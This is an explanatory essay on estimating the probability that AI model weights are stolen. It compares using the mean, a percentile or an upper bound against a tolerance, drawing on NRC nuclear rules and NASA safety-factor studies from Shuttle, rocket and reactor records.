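The team should have asked what share of the attackers who reach the weights also copy them out. That share is 53%, because half of the attackers who get that far have the credential. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does ask experts for each stage's chance of success given success at the previous one. This is correct in principle, but the experts have to work out in their heads what kind of attacker is likely to have got that far. The models also record each stage only as a success or a failure, so they don't capture how the attacker got through.

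Putting the credential into the model is safer. Murray and colleagues describe adding a common cause that affects several stages, so that each simulated attacker has the credential at every stage or at none. If analysts suspect a link but can't name its cause, they can use a copula, a function that ties distributions together without changing any of them individually. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models to keep the models simple. They also left out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, which probably makes the estimated risk too low, because an easier target should attract more attempts.

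Ignoring a shared cause understates the risk when an attacker has to pass several stages in sequence, but overstates it when the attacker has alternative routes. For example, if two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. If both depend on the same credential, that chance may be only 10%.

The experts' uncertainty about the probabilities of two stages can be correlated even when the stages themselves are independent. For example, the developer may be unsure about both probabilities because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers are. If one probability is higher than expected, the other probably is too, so the simulation should sample them jointly. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. In their example of two valves whose failure rates are estimated from the same data, ignoring the correlation makes the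 average probability of both valves failing 2.7 times too low.

The example developer assumes that its uncertainties about the two stages are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the median would stay at 0.5%, but the mean would rise to about 2.6% and the 95th percentile to almost 10%. The mean would then exceed the tolerance even though no best guess had changed. Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by taking all the values in a given draw from the same expert, so that one pessimist's high estimates stay together.

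### Mistaking the median for the mean

Reporting 0.5% as the example developer's "expected" theft probability understates the expected value by a factor of 2.7. A regulator who used that figure for 200 such developers would plan for one theft a year, but the models imply between two and three.

The gap is typical of this kind of model. A 1997 policy paper cited by Drouin and colleagues found that the mean in a typical nuclear risk assessment falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. The example developer's mean is at the 76th. In the ransom scenario, the human experts' distribution was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile.

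Best guesses make the problem worse, because experts tend to give the single most likely value, which in a distribution like this one is even lower than the median. For the three inputs in the table, the most likely values are 0.26 campaigns, 5.2% and 5.2%. Their product is 0.07%, about a nineteenth of the mean. The model of the ransom scenario therefore fits a distribution to each best guess and its range, then samples from those distributions instead of multiplying the best guesses.

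The mean also depends on how wide the experts make their ranges. If the example developer were 95% sure that the true value was at most four times the median, instead of ten, the mean would fall from 1.33% to 0.71%. Overconfidence therefore makes the risk look smaller even if the best guess is right. In the scenario of espionage by a leading state, using AI seemed to reduce the risk. The researchers think this was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, and partly because it gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those for attackers without AI.

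Which of these numbers to compare with the tolerance is a separate decision, but whoever reports one has to say which it is.

### When the experts disagree about the model

So far the experts have disagreed only about the inputs. Now suppose half of them reject the assumption that every campaign has the same chance of success. They think attackers learn from each failure, and their model gives theft probabilities four times as high throughout.

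| Figure (invented) | Same chance each time | Attackers learn | Equal-weight average | Probability box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% to 2% |
| Mean | 1.33% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 1.33% to 5.3% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 20% | 13% | 5% to 20% |
| Chance that the theft probability is over 2% | 16% | 50% | 33% | 16% to 50% |

The simplest response is to report both distributions. Touzet and colleagues summarize risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale for ranking ways of describing uncertainty. A single curve that combines all the uncertainties ranks near the top. The highest level is a family of curves, where the distance between them shows how far the experts or data sources disagree.

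A *probability box* turns such a family into bounds. Each model gives, for every possible theft probability, the chance that the true probability is no higher. Plotting these chances produces one rising curve per model, and the box is the area between the outermost curves. The analyst claims that the right curve lies somewhere in the box, but not that it is near the middle.

Probability boxes are also useful when nobody knows how the stages depend on each other. If the chance of passing each of two stages is 10%, averaged over all attackers, the chance of passing both must be between 0% and 10%. With one campaign every two years, the theft probability is then at most 4.9%. That bound is reliable but too wide to show whether the developer meets a 2% tolerance. Murray and colleagues considered methods of this family and said that they represent uncertain beliefs cleanly but can be computationally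 demanding. A box also covers only the models put into it, so it doesn't capture completeness uncertainty.

### Whether to average the experts

Averaging gives the decision-maker a single distribution, which is convenient if the rule calls for one number. It also has a sound basis in probability theory, since someone who thinks the two models are equally likely to be right should put the chance of a theft next year at the average of their means, or 3.3%. Touzet and colleagues point out that averaging over a diverse panel can also cancel out individual biases.

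Murray and colleagues give each expert equal weight and average their whole distributions, not just their best guesses, which keeps the extreme values. In the example, the averaged distribution has a 95th percentile of 13%, far above the 5% that half the experts would give. But a reader who sees only the averaged distribution can't tell whether it is wide because the experts disagree or because they are all unsure.

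Averaging does not cancel errors that the experts share, and equal weights may give a badly informed expert too much influence. An outlier can also decide the result. If eight experts put the mean at 1% and a ninth puts it at 15%, the average is 2.6% and the developer fails because of one person. Dropping that person would be risky, because they may be the only one who knows about attacks that never became public. The panel should find out why the ninth expert differs before calculating an average.

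Averaging is easiest to defend when the experts accept the same model and differ only about its inputs. When they disagree about the model, the developer should publish the separate distributions and the weights along with any average, so that readers can substitute their own weights. The exact weights may not matter much. In the example, the averaged mean exceeds the 2% tolerance if the learning model's weight is more than about one-sixth, so an expert who would give it 30% and one who would give it 60% would both conclude that the mean is over the tolerance. If the experts can't agree whether the weight should be above or below one-sixth, the developer has no defensible average and can use only the bounds.

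## Choosing between the mean, a percentile and an upper bound

The example developer meets its 2% tolerance if it uses the modeled mean of 1.33%, but exceeds it if it uses the 95th percentile of 5%. Each choice follows from an assumption about how serious mistakes are, so a decision-maker can choose by asking which assumption fits weight theft.

### Why the mean is the default

Suppose running its model for another year is worth $200 million to the example developer, and a theft would cost it $10 billion. (Both figures are invented, and a regulator would count the benefits and losses to the public instead.) If the developer knew the theft probability, *p*, its expected loss from theft would be *p* × $10 billion. This loss equals the $200 million benefit when *p* is 2%, and finding this break-even point is one way to set the tolerance.

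The developer doesn't know *p*, but it can work out the expected loss for each of its thousand equally credible versions of the theft model and take the average. The cost of a theft, *L*, is the same in every version, so it comes outside the average:

average of (*p* × *L*) = *L* × (average of *p*)

With a mean theft probability of 1.33%, the expected loss is $133 million. The benefit is larger, so the developer passes the test. The median, the 95th percentile and the width of the distribution don't affect this result. A developer that knew its theft probability was exactly 1.33% would have the same expected loss and should make the same decision.

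The mean is also the developer's own probability that a theft will happen this year. To see this, imagine picking one of the thousand versions at random and then letting a theft happen with the probability in that version. Over many repetitions, 1.33% of the years would contain a theft. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, write the same thing as an integral for a safety system that may fail when needed:

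P(failure) = ∫ *p* f(*p*) d*p*

Here f(*p*) is the distribution of an expert's beliefs about *p*. A developer that took bets on a theft at odds based on its median of 0.5% would expect to lose money.

The mean therefore already includes an allowance for epistemic uncertainty. Bloomfield and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using a safety standard that sorts systems into bands by their probability of failure. In their example, an imaginary expert thinks the most likely value is 0.003, in the middle of the band from 0.001 to 0.01. If the expert becomes less sure but keeps the same most likely value, the mean rises. Once the expert's confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.01 falls under about 67%, the mean exceeds 0.01 and belongs in the next, less safe band. Bloomfield and colleagues think this supports safety assessors' habit of placing a system one band lower in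 safety than the evidence suggests because they are unsure of it.

Another advantage of means is that they can be added. Suppose there are two independent routes to the weights. The developer thinks that each has a 4% chance of being open, and that an open route would give a 30% chance of theft. The 95th percentile for each route is zero, but the chance that at least one route is open is almost 8%, so the 95th percentile for the two together is 30%. The means are 1.2% for each route and about 2.4% in total, which correctly puts the developer over its tolerance. Splitting a tolerance between several classes of attacker also works only if the developer compares means.

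Without an explicit distribution, an analyst can't calculate an expected value and can only bound the possibilities (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019, *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*).

### What a percentile rule assumes

A decision-maker may care more about reaching the right verdict than about the average loss. A wrong pass occurs when the developer passes but the true theft probability is above the tolerance, and a wrong fail occurs when the developer fails but the true value is below it. Suppose a wrong fail carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong pass carries a penalty of *k*. Let *q* be the chance that the theft probability exceeds the tolerance.

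Passing then costs *k* × *q* on average, and failing costs 1 − *q*. Passing is cheaper when *kq* is less than 1 − *q*, which rearranges to:

pass only if *q* < 1 / (1 + *k*)

This is a percentile rule. If *k* is 9, for example, *q* has to be below 10%, so the 90th percentile has to be below the tolerance.

| Cost of a wrong pass, in wrong fails (*k*) | Highest acceptable chance of being over the tolerance | Percentile to compare | Example developer's value (invented) | Verdict at 2% |
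|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50th | 0.5% | Pass |
| 3 | 25% | 75th | 1.3% | Pass |
| 5 | 17% | 83rd | 1.9% | Pass |
| 9 | 10% | 90th | 3.0% | Fail |
| 19 | 5% | 95th | 5.0% | Fail |
| 99 | 1% | 99th | 13% | Fail |

A regulator that requires the 95th percentile to be below the tolerance is acting as if one wrong pass were as bad as 19 wrong fails. The regulator may believe this, but 95% is also the customary confidence level in statistics, so it is easy to adopt without considering how bad each error is. The example developer has a 16% chance that its theft probability is over 2%, so it passes only if a wrong pass is less than about 5 times as bad as a wrong fail.

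The rule's weakness is that every wrong pass costs the same. A true theft probability of 2.1% counts as much as one of 60%. Two more invented developers show what can go wrong:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely situation | 90% chance that *p* is 0.5% | 96% chance that *p* is 0.1% |
| Alternative | 10% chance that *p* is 2.2% | 4% chance that *p* is 60% |
| 95th percentile | 2.2% (fail) | 0.1% (pass) |
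| Mean | 0.67% (pass) | 2.5% (fail) |

Developer B might believe there is a 4% chance that a foreign intelligence agency already employs one of its administrators. By its own estimate, B is almost four times as likely as Developer A to have its weights stolen this year, yet the 95th-percentile rule passes B and fails A. The rule ignores how high the theft probability is in the worst 5% of cases, which account for nearly all of B's risk.

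Bloomfield and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment with 12 safety experts, who judged how likely a safety system was to fail when needed. Three of them had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but their distribution had a mean of 0.01. With a limit of 0.01, a rule based on the 90th percentile would have narrowly passed a system whose mean failure probability equalled the limit.

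The mean rule also penalizes wrong passes more than wrong fails, but the penalty depends on how far the theft probability is from the tolerance. When the example developer is over its tolerance, its theft probability averages about 5.5%, which is 3.5 points above the tolerance. When it is under, the average is about 0.5%, or 1.5 points below. If a theft costs $10 billion, the average wrong pass costs about $345 million and the average wrong fail about $146 million, a ratio of 2.4. To justify a *k* of 19, the developer would need a reason to weight wrong passes about eight times more heavily than this ratio does.

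Drouin and colleagues note that the mean of a typical nuclear risk assessment lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles. Requiring that mean to be below a limit is therefore about as strict as using a percentile rule with *k* between 2 and 4, so comparing means is not especially lenient.

A percentile rule fits cases where the cost jumps once the theft probability exceeds the tolerance. If a company publishes a tolerance of 2% and faces legal fines for exceeding its own limits, a small overshoot may cost it as much as a large one. But that cost falls on the company, and for the public a theft probability of 2.1% is hardly worse than 1.9%.

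### Other arguments for an upper bound

A company that is especially averse to theft can lower its tolerance and still compare it with the mean. For one model in one year, the only outcomes are theft and no theft, so the expected loss is proportional to the mean however large the company counts the loss. If the company considers a theft worse than a $10 billion loss, it can count the loss as $20 billion, which lowers its tolerance from 2% to 1%. The example developer, with a mean of 1.33%, then fails. People often defend upper bounds as ordinary caution, since a theft could ruin a company or do lasting harm, but comparing the 95th percentile with the lower tolerance would count the same aversion twice.

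Some people would also rather face a known 2% probability than an uncertain one that averages 2%, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. This preference is a reason to give pessimistic versions of the risk model extra weight, which leads to a number above the mean, but it isn't a reason to choose the 95th percentile in particular.

The most cautious approach is to plan for the worst case. Youngblood and Dezfuli call this "very often a bad idea", because it either requires more margin than is worthwhile or misses problems that don't arise in the worst case. For model weights, the worst case is near-certain theft, so every developer would fail to meet the tolerance, however good its defenses were.

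A better argument is that thefts may do more damage when they are more likely. This is plausible because an attacker who is more capable than the developer expected is more likely to succeed and probably better able to use the weights. The cost *L* is then no longer the same in every version of the model, and the simple mean is too low. Suppose that a theft probability ten times higher goes with ten times as much damage per theft. The expected loss then grows with the square of *p*. Averaged over the example developer's distribution, it equals the expected loss at a known theft probability of about 3.5%, so the developer does not meet the tolerance.

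The 3.5% is still an average, but it gives more weight to the high versions. The 95th percentile would be too high for the example developer (5%) and far too low for Developer B (0.1%). So when losses grow faster than the probability, a corrected mean is more appropriate than a percentile.

#### Analysts who want to pass

Developers usually estimate their own theft probability and would like it to be low. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe how this can affect a risk model even when the analysts are honest. Analysts put less effort into further modeling once a result looks good enough to make the case, so they end up looking harder for errors that made the estimate too high than for errors that made it too low.

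In their example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began in 1988 to require every nuclear plant to search for severe accident weaknesses. The NRC did not officially require any particular result, but most plants reported accident frequencies comfortably within the value they believed it had in mind. Some of those numbers may well have been right, but a regulator couldn't tell which ones from the numbers alone.

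Using the 95th percentile instead of the mean corrects an overconfident developer's estimate less than a candid one's, although the overconfident estimate needs more correction. The example developer's 95th percentile is ten times its median and 3.75 times its mean. If the developer admitted to less uncertainty and put its 95th percentile at four times the median, that percentile would be only 2.8 times the mean.

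A percentile rule also gives developers a stronger incentive to gather evidence that narrows the range, which a regulator may want. This works only if the regulator can tell whether a range is narrow because of evidence or optimism.

If analysts with a stake in the result tend to estimate too low, the direct remedy is to find out by how much and raise the mean by that amount. Youngblood and Dezfuli also suggest working backwards through the model from the risk limit to see what the analysts had to count on to meet it. For the nuclear plants, a database recorded which safety functions each plant had relied on. A regulator could ask the example developer which controls keep an attacker's chance of copying out the weights at 10%, and then check those controls.

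#### Errors that many developers share

If a regulator is responsible for ten companies like the example developer, and all ten used the same theft model and the same experts, the errors in their estimates won't cancel out. If the true theft probability is 5% at one company, it is then 5% at all of them.

Shared errors don't change the expected number of thefts. Ten companies with a mean of 1.33% should expect 0.13 thefts a year between them, whether their errors are shared or not. They do make clusters more likely. With independent errors, the chance of two or more thefts in the same year is about 0.7%. If all ten companies have the same unknown theft probability, it is about 1.9%. (Both figures assume that thefts at different companies are otherwise independent.)

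Whether the clustering of thefts matters depends on how the harm grows with their number. If two thefts are twice as bad as one, the regulator can keep using means. If several thefts in a year would be much worse than that, perhaps because so many copies would make later control of the technology hopeless, the regulator has a good reason to look at the high end of the distribution. It should do this for the industry as a whole, by limiting the chance of a cluster or a high percentile of the total risk. Applying a 95th-percentile rule to each company separately would not serve this purpose, because it would not distinguish between shared and independent errors.

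### How the US nuclear regulator compares

The NRC has compared uncertain probabilities with limits for decades, and its main rule uses the mean. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies when a plant's owner wants to change its licensed design or operation. The main measure is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor core. The NRC treats an increase below one in a million as very small. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner has to show that the plant's total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

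The guide states that the "appropriate numerical measures to use in the initial comparison" of a plant's results with these limits "are mean values", because of how the NRC developed the limits. An NRC staff paper (1999) explains that the agency's safety goals allow for uncertainty implicitly, because the NRC set them in terms of the mean. Comparing a 95th percentile with such a limit would apply a much stricter standard than the NRC intended. The same is true of a theft tolerance that a decision-maker set by weighing expected losses, as above.

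The NRC describes the lines between its regions as "intentionally blurry", and asks for more detail the closer a result comes to a limit. If the result is far below the limit, a simple bounding calculation may be enough. According to the guide, the mean is an adequate way to handle uncertainty about the inputs, but there is no equally formal way to handle uncertainty about the model or about what it leaves out. For those, the owner has to look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would push the result towards the limit, and show that the result would generally still pass under them. An alternative counts as reasonable if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption in the model.

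The example developer's mean is close to its tolerance, at two-thirds of it. Half of its experts think that attackers learn from failed campaigns, and their version of the model has a mean of 5.3%. If their view is as well supported as the other half's, the developer would pass the NRC's initial comparison but fail to show that the result holds under both views.

In addition to comparing means, the NRC requires a plant to keep several independent layers of protection and sufficient engineering safety margins, whatever the calculated risk. The agency also chose to allow only small increases in risk, partly because of the uncertainties. An AI regulator that copied the comparison of means without these other requirements would adopt only part of the NRC's caution.

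### Where nuclear rules use upper bounds

Other nuclear rules do use upper bounds, including the "95/95" rule for some reactor calculations. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has one example for the storage of fresh fuel. A plant that chooses this calculation instead of an alarm system must work out the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons lost in its storage racks, assuming the racks hold the most reactive fuel and are flooded with plain water. The ratio must not exceed 0.95 "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level".

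Of the two percentages, the probability is the share of cases that the bound must cover, since the ratio varies with small differences in fuel and racks. The confidence is how sure the analyst must be that the bound covers that share, given a limited number of calculations or measurements. For example, an analyst who knows nothing about how the results vary can calculate 59 random cases and take the highest. The chance that all 59 lie below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the analyst can be just over 95% confident that the highest result covers at least 95% of all cases.

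This rule suits the storage racks because the harm from being wrong jumps at a ratio of 1, where a chain reaction sustains itself instead of dying out. The harm doesn't jump when a theft probability reaches 2%. The racks also have a physical property that varies from case to case, whereas the developer has one theft probability this year and doesn't know what it is.

A developer could still apply the 59-case method to its simulation, but this only protects against making too few draws, which the developer can fix by making 10,000. The highest of 59 draws from the example distribution would typically be about 12%, well over the actual 95th percentile of 5%.

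A draft guide that the NRC issued in July 2026 is a more useful precedent because it applies upper bounds to frequencies, which are much closer to theft probabilities. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from experts who advise the NRC, the draft would sort the events that can start an accident by the upper 95% confidence bound on their frequency. Events at or above one in 10,000 per reactor-year would get the traditional conservative analysis. Those between one in a million and one in 10,000 would get a realistic one, and plants could generally leave out rarer events. The draft does not use these bounds to judge a plant's total risk.

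The committee considered the approach viable but suggested adding limits on the consequences within each class so that the sorting reflects risk and not only frequency.

A high percentile makes sense for this kind of sorting because wrongly keeping a negligible attack route in the theft model only wastes some of the example developer's analysts' time, while wrongly dropping an important one leaves that part of the risk out of every later calculation. A *k* of 19 is easy to defend here, so the developer could require the 95th percentile of a route's theft probability to be below, say, 0.01% before dropping it, and then compare the mean of everything that remains with the tolerance. It would also have to check that the combined risk from the dropped routes is negligible.

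### What a confidence bound leaves out

An upper bound covers only the uncertainty included in the calculation. The NRC's guide describes the distributions in a risk assessment as "conditional on the underlying model being correct", and the same condition applies to any percentile of those distributions.

Published risk figures for nuclear reactors give an idea of how much this can matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compared figures for reactors with practically the same design. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built as twins, but some events were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. At Indian Point in New York, two adjacent reactors of the same design had different owners, and the calculated accident probability was more than 25% higher for one than for the other. Differences in how the plants were run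 may explain part of these gaps, and the analysts' assumptions may explain part too. A 95% bound calculated by one team covers that team's uncertainty about its own inputs, so it need not include the answer of a team that made different assumptions.

The example developer's bound of 5% has this problem. If attackers learn from their failures, as half of its experts think, there is a 26% chance that the theft probability is above 5%, so the developer would be stating 95% confidence in a bound that deserves only 74%.

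Using a higher percentile adds less confidence than it seems to. The 99th percentile of the same distribution is 13%, but if attackers learn, that bound holds with only about 91% confidence. An attack route that nobody listed is missing from the mean, the 95th percentile and the 99th percentile, so the size of the correction has to come from evidence outside the model.

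## Setting a safety factor from past underestimates of risk

In structural engineering, a safety factor compares two physical quantities, the load on a structure and the load it can bear. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor for US transport airplanes at 1.5, so a wing that will carry at most 100 tonnes in service must hold 150. The eCFR sets the same factor for helicopters.

A small change in this factor can have a large effect on the probability of failure. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, considered a part of fixed strength under a load that follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5% of its average. A part that can bear 1.155 times the average load fails in 1 case in 1,000, and one that can bear 1.24 times the average fails in 1 case in a million. The factor needed depends heavily on the shape of the curve, though.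 Under an exponential distribution, where extreme loads are far more common, the part would have to bear 6.9 times the average load to fail in only 1 case in 1,000.

A factor applied to a probability reduces it only in proportion. If the example developer divides its tolerance by 1.5, the permitted theft probability falls from 2% to 1.33%. The engineers' familiar 1.5 is therefore no guide to the factor that a theft model needs. Even for aircraft, 1.5 provides only part of the protection. Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, calculated that it corresponds by itself to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Cautious assumptions about materials, together with certification tests, reduce this to about 1 in 10 million.

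Extra strength can also prevent failures that nobody foresaw. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, describe an emergency shutdown at a nuclear plant in Texas in 1995. Three of the 57 control rods, which stop the chain reaction, got stuck a few inches above the bottom of the core. The rods had passed their test after the last refueling, and an investigation found that the fuel assemblies tended to buckle after exposure to radiation. The reactor still stayed shut down, because its designers had given the rods more stopping power than a shutdown required.

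A safety factor lowers the theft probability that the developer has to reach, but doesn't itself make theft harder. The developer then has to improve its defenses or fail the comparison. NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) likens this kind of margin to a budget reserve and distinguishes it from extra strength in a component. The closest equivalent of extra strength would be defenses built for a stronger attacker than the developer expects, such as level 4 protection where level 3 seems sufficient.

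### What risk models missed on the Space Shuttle

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, is the most direct attempt to measure how much models underestimate risk. Unknown risks are absent from the model, while underappreciated risks are included with far too low a probability. The *margin ratio* is the risk missing from the model's estimate for either reason, divided by that estimate. The safety factor is this ratio plus one.

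NASA had long required reserves for a spacecraft's mass, cost and schedule, but not for its calculated accident probability. Benjamin and colleagues point out that omitting a margin amounts to assuming the missed risks are small.

For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues started from a detailed risk model that NASA built after the 2003 Columbia accident. Other analysts had already used this model to estimate the chance of losing the crew on each earlier flight, given the design at the time and everything NASA learned later. Benjamin's team made a second version that leaves out the lessons of Columbia and of the 1986 Challenger accident. It gives debris strikes and booster failures, which caused the two accidents, the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned them after NASA's improvements. The difference between the two versions is an estimate of the risk that a good model would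 have missed at the time.

For the first flight, the version with hindsight gives a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and the version without it gives 1 in 42, so the actual risk was about 3.5 times what a model would have shown. That ratio was about 5 before the 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger accident, and about 3 before the 87th.

NASA's engineers already knew that the seals in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated how likely these failures were. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the underestimates mostly to overconfidence after earlier successes and to poor checking of the models.

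These Shuttle figures have three weaknesses. First, the prediction behind the factor of 5 is a later reconstruction of what a careful analyst would have concluded at the time. Real predictions were sometimes much worse. In 1982, a consultancy relying on engineering judgment put the chance of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, at least 80 times lower than the hindsight estimate for the first flight. A year later, another firm made more use of data and got about 1 in 35, which is too low by a factor of 3.

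The hindsight estimate could also be too high. Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been only about 12%.

The handbook recommends learning about missed risks from programs with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses. Risk models for those programs are the most likely to have left out risks, so a safety factor based on them will probably be too high for a typical program.

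### Rockets and reactors

Launch vehicles provide many more failures to count. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems up to 1999. The 15 systems that had flown at least five times failed in 21 of their first 75 launches (five each), or 28%. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems was 6.8%, about a quarter as high.

This compares new rockets with mature ones, though, and not with a prediction. Most of the programs never had a risk model. Some of the improvement also came from better hardware, which would have reduced the known risks too. For three families of rockets, Benjamin and colleagues used the way the failure rate fell over time to separate the two effects:

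| Launch system | Total early risk, as a multiple of known early risk | Known early risk, as a multiple of mature risk |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 10 | 2.0 |
| Atlas | 3 | 1.6 |
| Delta | 1 | 1.7 |

The order is plausible because the Soviet Union developed Soyuz and Molniya hurriedly early in the Cold War, while Delta was an improved version of an existing rocket, Thor, whose worst faults had already shown up. The exact values are less reliable. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas, and they acknowledge that other methods give significantly different results.

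The total risk halved about every 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. A developer can't count on the same improvement, since a theft may go unnoticed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, also warns that until a vehicle is very mature, its actual reliability is "typically far lower" than its designers intended. The warning appears in *AC 450.131-1 Probability of Failure*, draft guidance that the Department of Transportation put out for comment. Under the draft, the operator of a rocket with fewer than two flights must base the failure probability on the flights of similar vehicles, and may use a risk model only if the model's results agree with that record.

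Nuclear reactors are the one case where Benjamin and colleagues could check a published prediction against what happened. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study estimated that a US reactor would have a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one every 5,000 years of operation, or four times the predicted rate.

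If the prediction had been right, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75. The three that occurred are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true average between 0.62 and 8.8, by the standard method for counts of rare events. Dividing by 0.75 gives a ratio of actual to predicted risk between about 0.8 and 12. The record therefore suggests that the study underestimated the risk, but three accidents are too few to rule out that it was right. In addition, two of the three happened outside the US, in reactors that the study wasn't meant to describe.

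Benjamin and colleagues add that the first two accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which would make the early risk ten times the prediction. But they chose that period knowing when the accidents had happened, and a period that ends soon after an accident makes the rate look high.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than the ratio. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that risk models of the time left out. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk, but note that some people would disagree. That leaves one accident from known causes in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction. On this count, the study was roughly right about the risks it included, but the risks it omitted were about twice as large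 in total.

They also cite some looser analogies. In older data on mechanical and hydraulic equipment, early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate, and in US Army systems up to 6 times. Halving these figures to allow for better technology gives safety factors of about 6 and 3. Four large space programs, including the Hubble telescope, cost between 3 and 5 times their first estimates. These overruns show that project teams tend to be optimistic, but they are weak evidence of the size of an error in a probability.

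### NASA's margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues used this evidence to write guidelines for systems that have not yet operated. In the table, "new technology" also covers new combinations of existing technology, designs scaled up beyond what their builders understand, and systems whose parts depend closely on each other.

| Margin ratio | Safety factor | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
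| 0 | 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has leveled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 | Mild time pressure at most; safety comes before cost and schedule; inclusive management; no new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | 3 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule matter at least as much as safety; management tends to be hierarchical; new technology | Atlas |
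| About 2 | 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | The Shuttle, if it had had its later improvements from the start |
| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety; management tends to be hierarchical; new technology | The Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | 10 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule matters much more than safety; very hierarchical management; technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya |

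The analysts consider a ratio of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. The order of the rows is easier to defend than the numbers, because most rows depend on a single launch system and the analysts described each program's management after they knew how often its rockets had failed. NASA presents the calculation to illustrate a method and doesn't argue for particular values. NASA's training course *Understanding Risk* (2024) still teaches that unknown and underappreciated risks can add to the total, a claim that doesn't depend on any particular ratio.

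The guidelines multiply the known risk instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Benjamin and colleagues justify this by pointing to how organizations respond to accidents. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also helped to detect damage from meteoroids and orbital debris. If most safety measures are this general, they reduce the missed risks along with the known ones, which a measure for only one specific scenario would not do.

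### Applying a ratio of 4 to the example developer

Suppose that the example developer is working under significant time pressure, gives its release schedule at least as much weight as security, has a fairly hierarchical management and uses new technology. The guidelines then suggest a margin ratio of 4 and a safety factor of 5, which the developer can apply to either side of the comparison:

- **Divide the tolerance.** The modeled mean has to be below 2% / 5 = 0.4%. It is 1.33%, more than three times too high.
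- **Multiply the mean.** The corrected theft probability is 1.33% × 5 = 6.65%, which is above the 2% tolerance. Of this, the model counts 1.33 percentage points and misses 5.32.

NASA's handbook uses the first method. It divides a 1% limit on total risk by 5, so the modeled risk has to be below 0.2%.

The developer passes with any safety factor up to 1.5. It fails with even the lowest factor in the guidelines for a new system, which is 2 and raises the mean to 2.66%. To pass, the developer would have to show that the risk its model leaves out is at most half the risk it includes, which would be hard to argue for a new type of target with almost no record.

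The safety factor should multiply the mean. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, explain that NASA compares its limits with the mean probability of losing a crew. They suggest setting aside part of the limit as a margin for risks outside the model, although NASA's limits don't specify how to allow for such risks. The handbook describes the margin as a best estimate of those risks, not a cautious one. Multiplying the developer's 95th percentile of 5% by 5 would give 25%, which is neither a best estimate nor a bound at any stated confidence.

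If the developer is unsure which factor applies, it can average the candidates. If 2, 3, 5 and 10 seem equally likely, it should use 5, for the same reason that the mean is the right summary of an uncertain theft probability. Averaging assumes that the factor is unrelated to the size of the modeled risk.

A safety factor has an effect only if the tolerance was set without it. In one of its examples, NASA starts from a known risk of 0.4% for a crewed launch with an escape system and doubles it to allow for missed risks, which gives an achievable limit of 0.8%. Dividing that limit by the same factor of 2 gives a requirement of 0.4% for the modeled risk, which equals the original known risk. The example developer set its tolerance by weighing the benefit of running the model against the cost of a theft, so its factor doesn't cancel out.

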